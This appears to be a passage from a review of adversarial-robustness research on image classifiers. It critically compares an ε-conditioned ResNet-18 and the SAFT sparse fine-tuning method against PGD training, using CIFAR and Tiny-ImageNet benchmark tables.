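Hou and Liu (2026) extend the idea of separate settings to a whole range of attack strengths in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*. Their network takes the attack limit ε as a second input. A small additional network turns ε into a scale Γ and a shift *B* for each channel of the intermediate features *h*:

$$h\ \longmapsto\ \big(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon)\big)\odot h+B(\varepsilon)$$

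where ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. During training, the radius varies randomly between 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, with radius 0 the most frequent in the best ResNet-18 version. All other weights are shared, so the additions make ResNet-18 only 4.6% larger.

On CIFAR-10, this network reached 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack of 8/255. When only a fifth of the training steps used radius 0, it reached 92.08% and 43.45%. The two numbers in each pair come from different settings of ε, so neither pair shows the huge improvement on PGD training that it appears to.

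| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD, 8/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training at 8/255 | 84.07 | 43.10 | 31.29 |
| PGD training at varying radii, no second input | 87.59 | 39.21 | – |
| Hou and Liu's network, set to 0 | 93.85 | 11.68 | – |
| Hou and Liu's network, set to 8/255 | 87.44 | 45.16 | 25.28 |

The network has to be told whether an image has been attacked and how strongly (ε), which Hou and Liu acknowledge is a limitation. With that information, an ordinary network could handle the clean images, and it reached 95.09% in the same experiments. A realistic comparison fixes ε at 8/255. On clean images, the network is then 3.4 points more accurate than one trained with PGD, and under PGD attack it is 2.1 points more accurate.

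The gain in robustness becomes a loss under AutoAttack. At 8/255, the adjustable ResNet-18 was 6 points less robust than the PGD-trained one, and a wide residual network was 13 points less robust, at 24.47% compared with 37.51%. Hou and Liu write that their network matches or beats the best PGD-trained network at every strength under all their attacks, but in their AutoAttack results it is less robust at 2, 4 and 8/255.

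The baseline is also unusually weak. It scores 31.29% under AutoAttack, about 15 points below the PGD-trained ResNet-18 in *Robust Alignment*. It was trained for 200 epochs with a weight decay 25 times smaller than that model's, so robust overfitting may have contributed. The method still saves storage because one network replaces five, but the results do not show that varied radii reduce the cost of robustness.

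### Fine-tuning a small share of the weights

If robustness depended on only a few of a network's weights, training could change those and leave the rest as they were in an accurate ordinary network. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) try this in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*. Their method, SAFT, has three steps:

1. Start from a network trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet, and train it adversarially for one pass over the new dataset.
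2. Add up the size of the loss gradient for each weight during that pass, and select the 5% of weights with the largest totals.
3. Continue adversarial training on the selected weights only.

Most of the SAFT experiments use ViT-B, a vision transformer that divides the image into small patches and relates them to each other. The next table compares SAFT with adversarial training of all the weights, using AutoAttack at 8/255 to measure robust accuracy.

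| Dataset | Ordinary clean (%) | All weights, clean (%) | SAFT, clean (%) | All weights, robust (%) | SAFT, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.26 | 85.04 | 82.55 | 41.16 | 41.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.10 | 64.14 | 62.60 | 22.58 | 21.80 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 80.94 | 58.82 | 54.40 | 14.92 | 14.34 |

SAFT kept nearly all of the robustness but increased the loss of clean accuracy on every dataset, by 1.5 to 4.4 points. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, however, it gained 0.8 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.3 points of robust accuracy. SAFT had a clearer advantage over LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models by training small added matrices. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, SAFT scored 3 points higher in both clean and robust accuracy.

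Memory use fell from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB, but training took as long as before. Wang, Ding and Wang state that the conflict between clean and robust accuracy remains.

One of their tests suggests why freezing most of the weights did not protect clean accuracy. They took a fully trained robust network and set the 5% of weights with the largest gradients to zero. Accuracy under PGD fell from 43.60% to 3.70%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.04% to 29.82%. Zeroing a random 5% lowered each by only 3 to 4 points. The weights that make the network robust are evidently also among the most important for classifying ordinary images.
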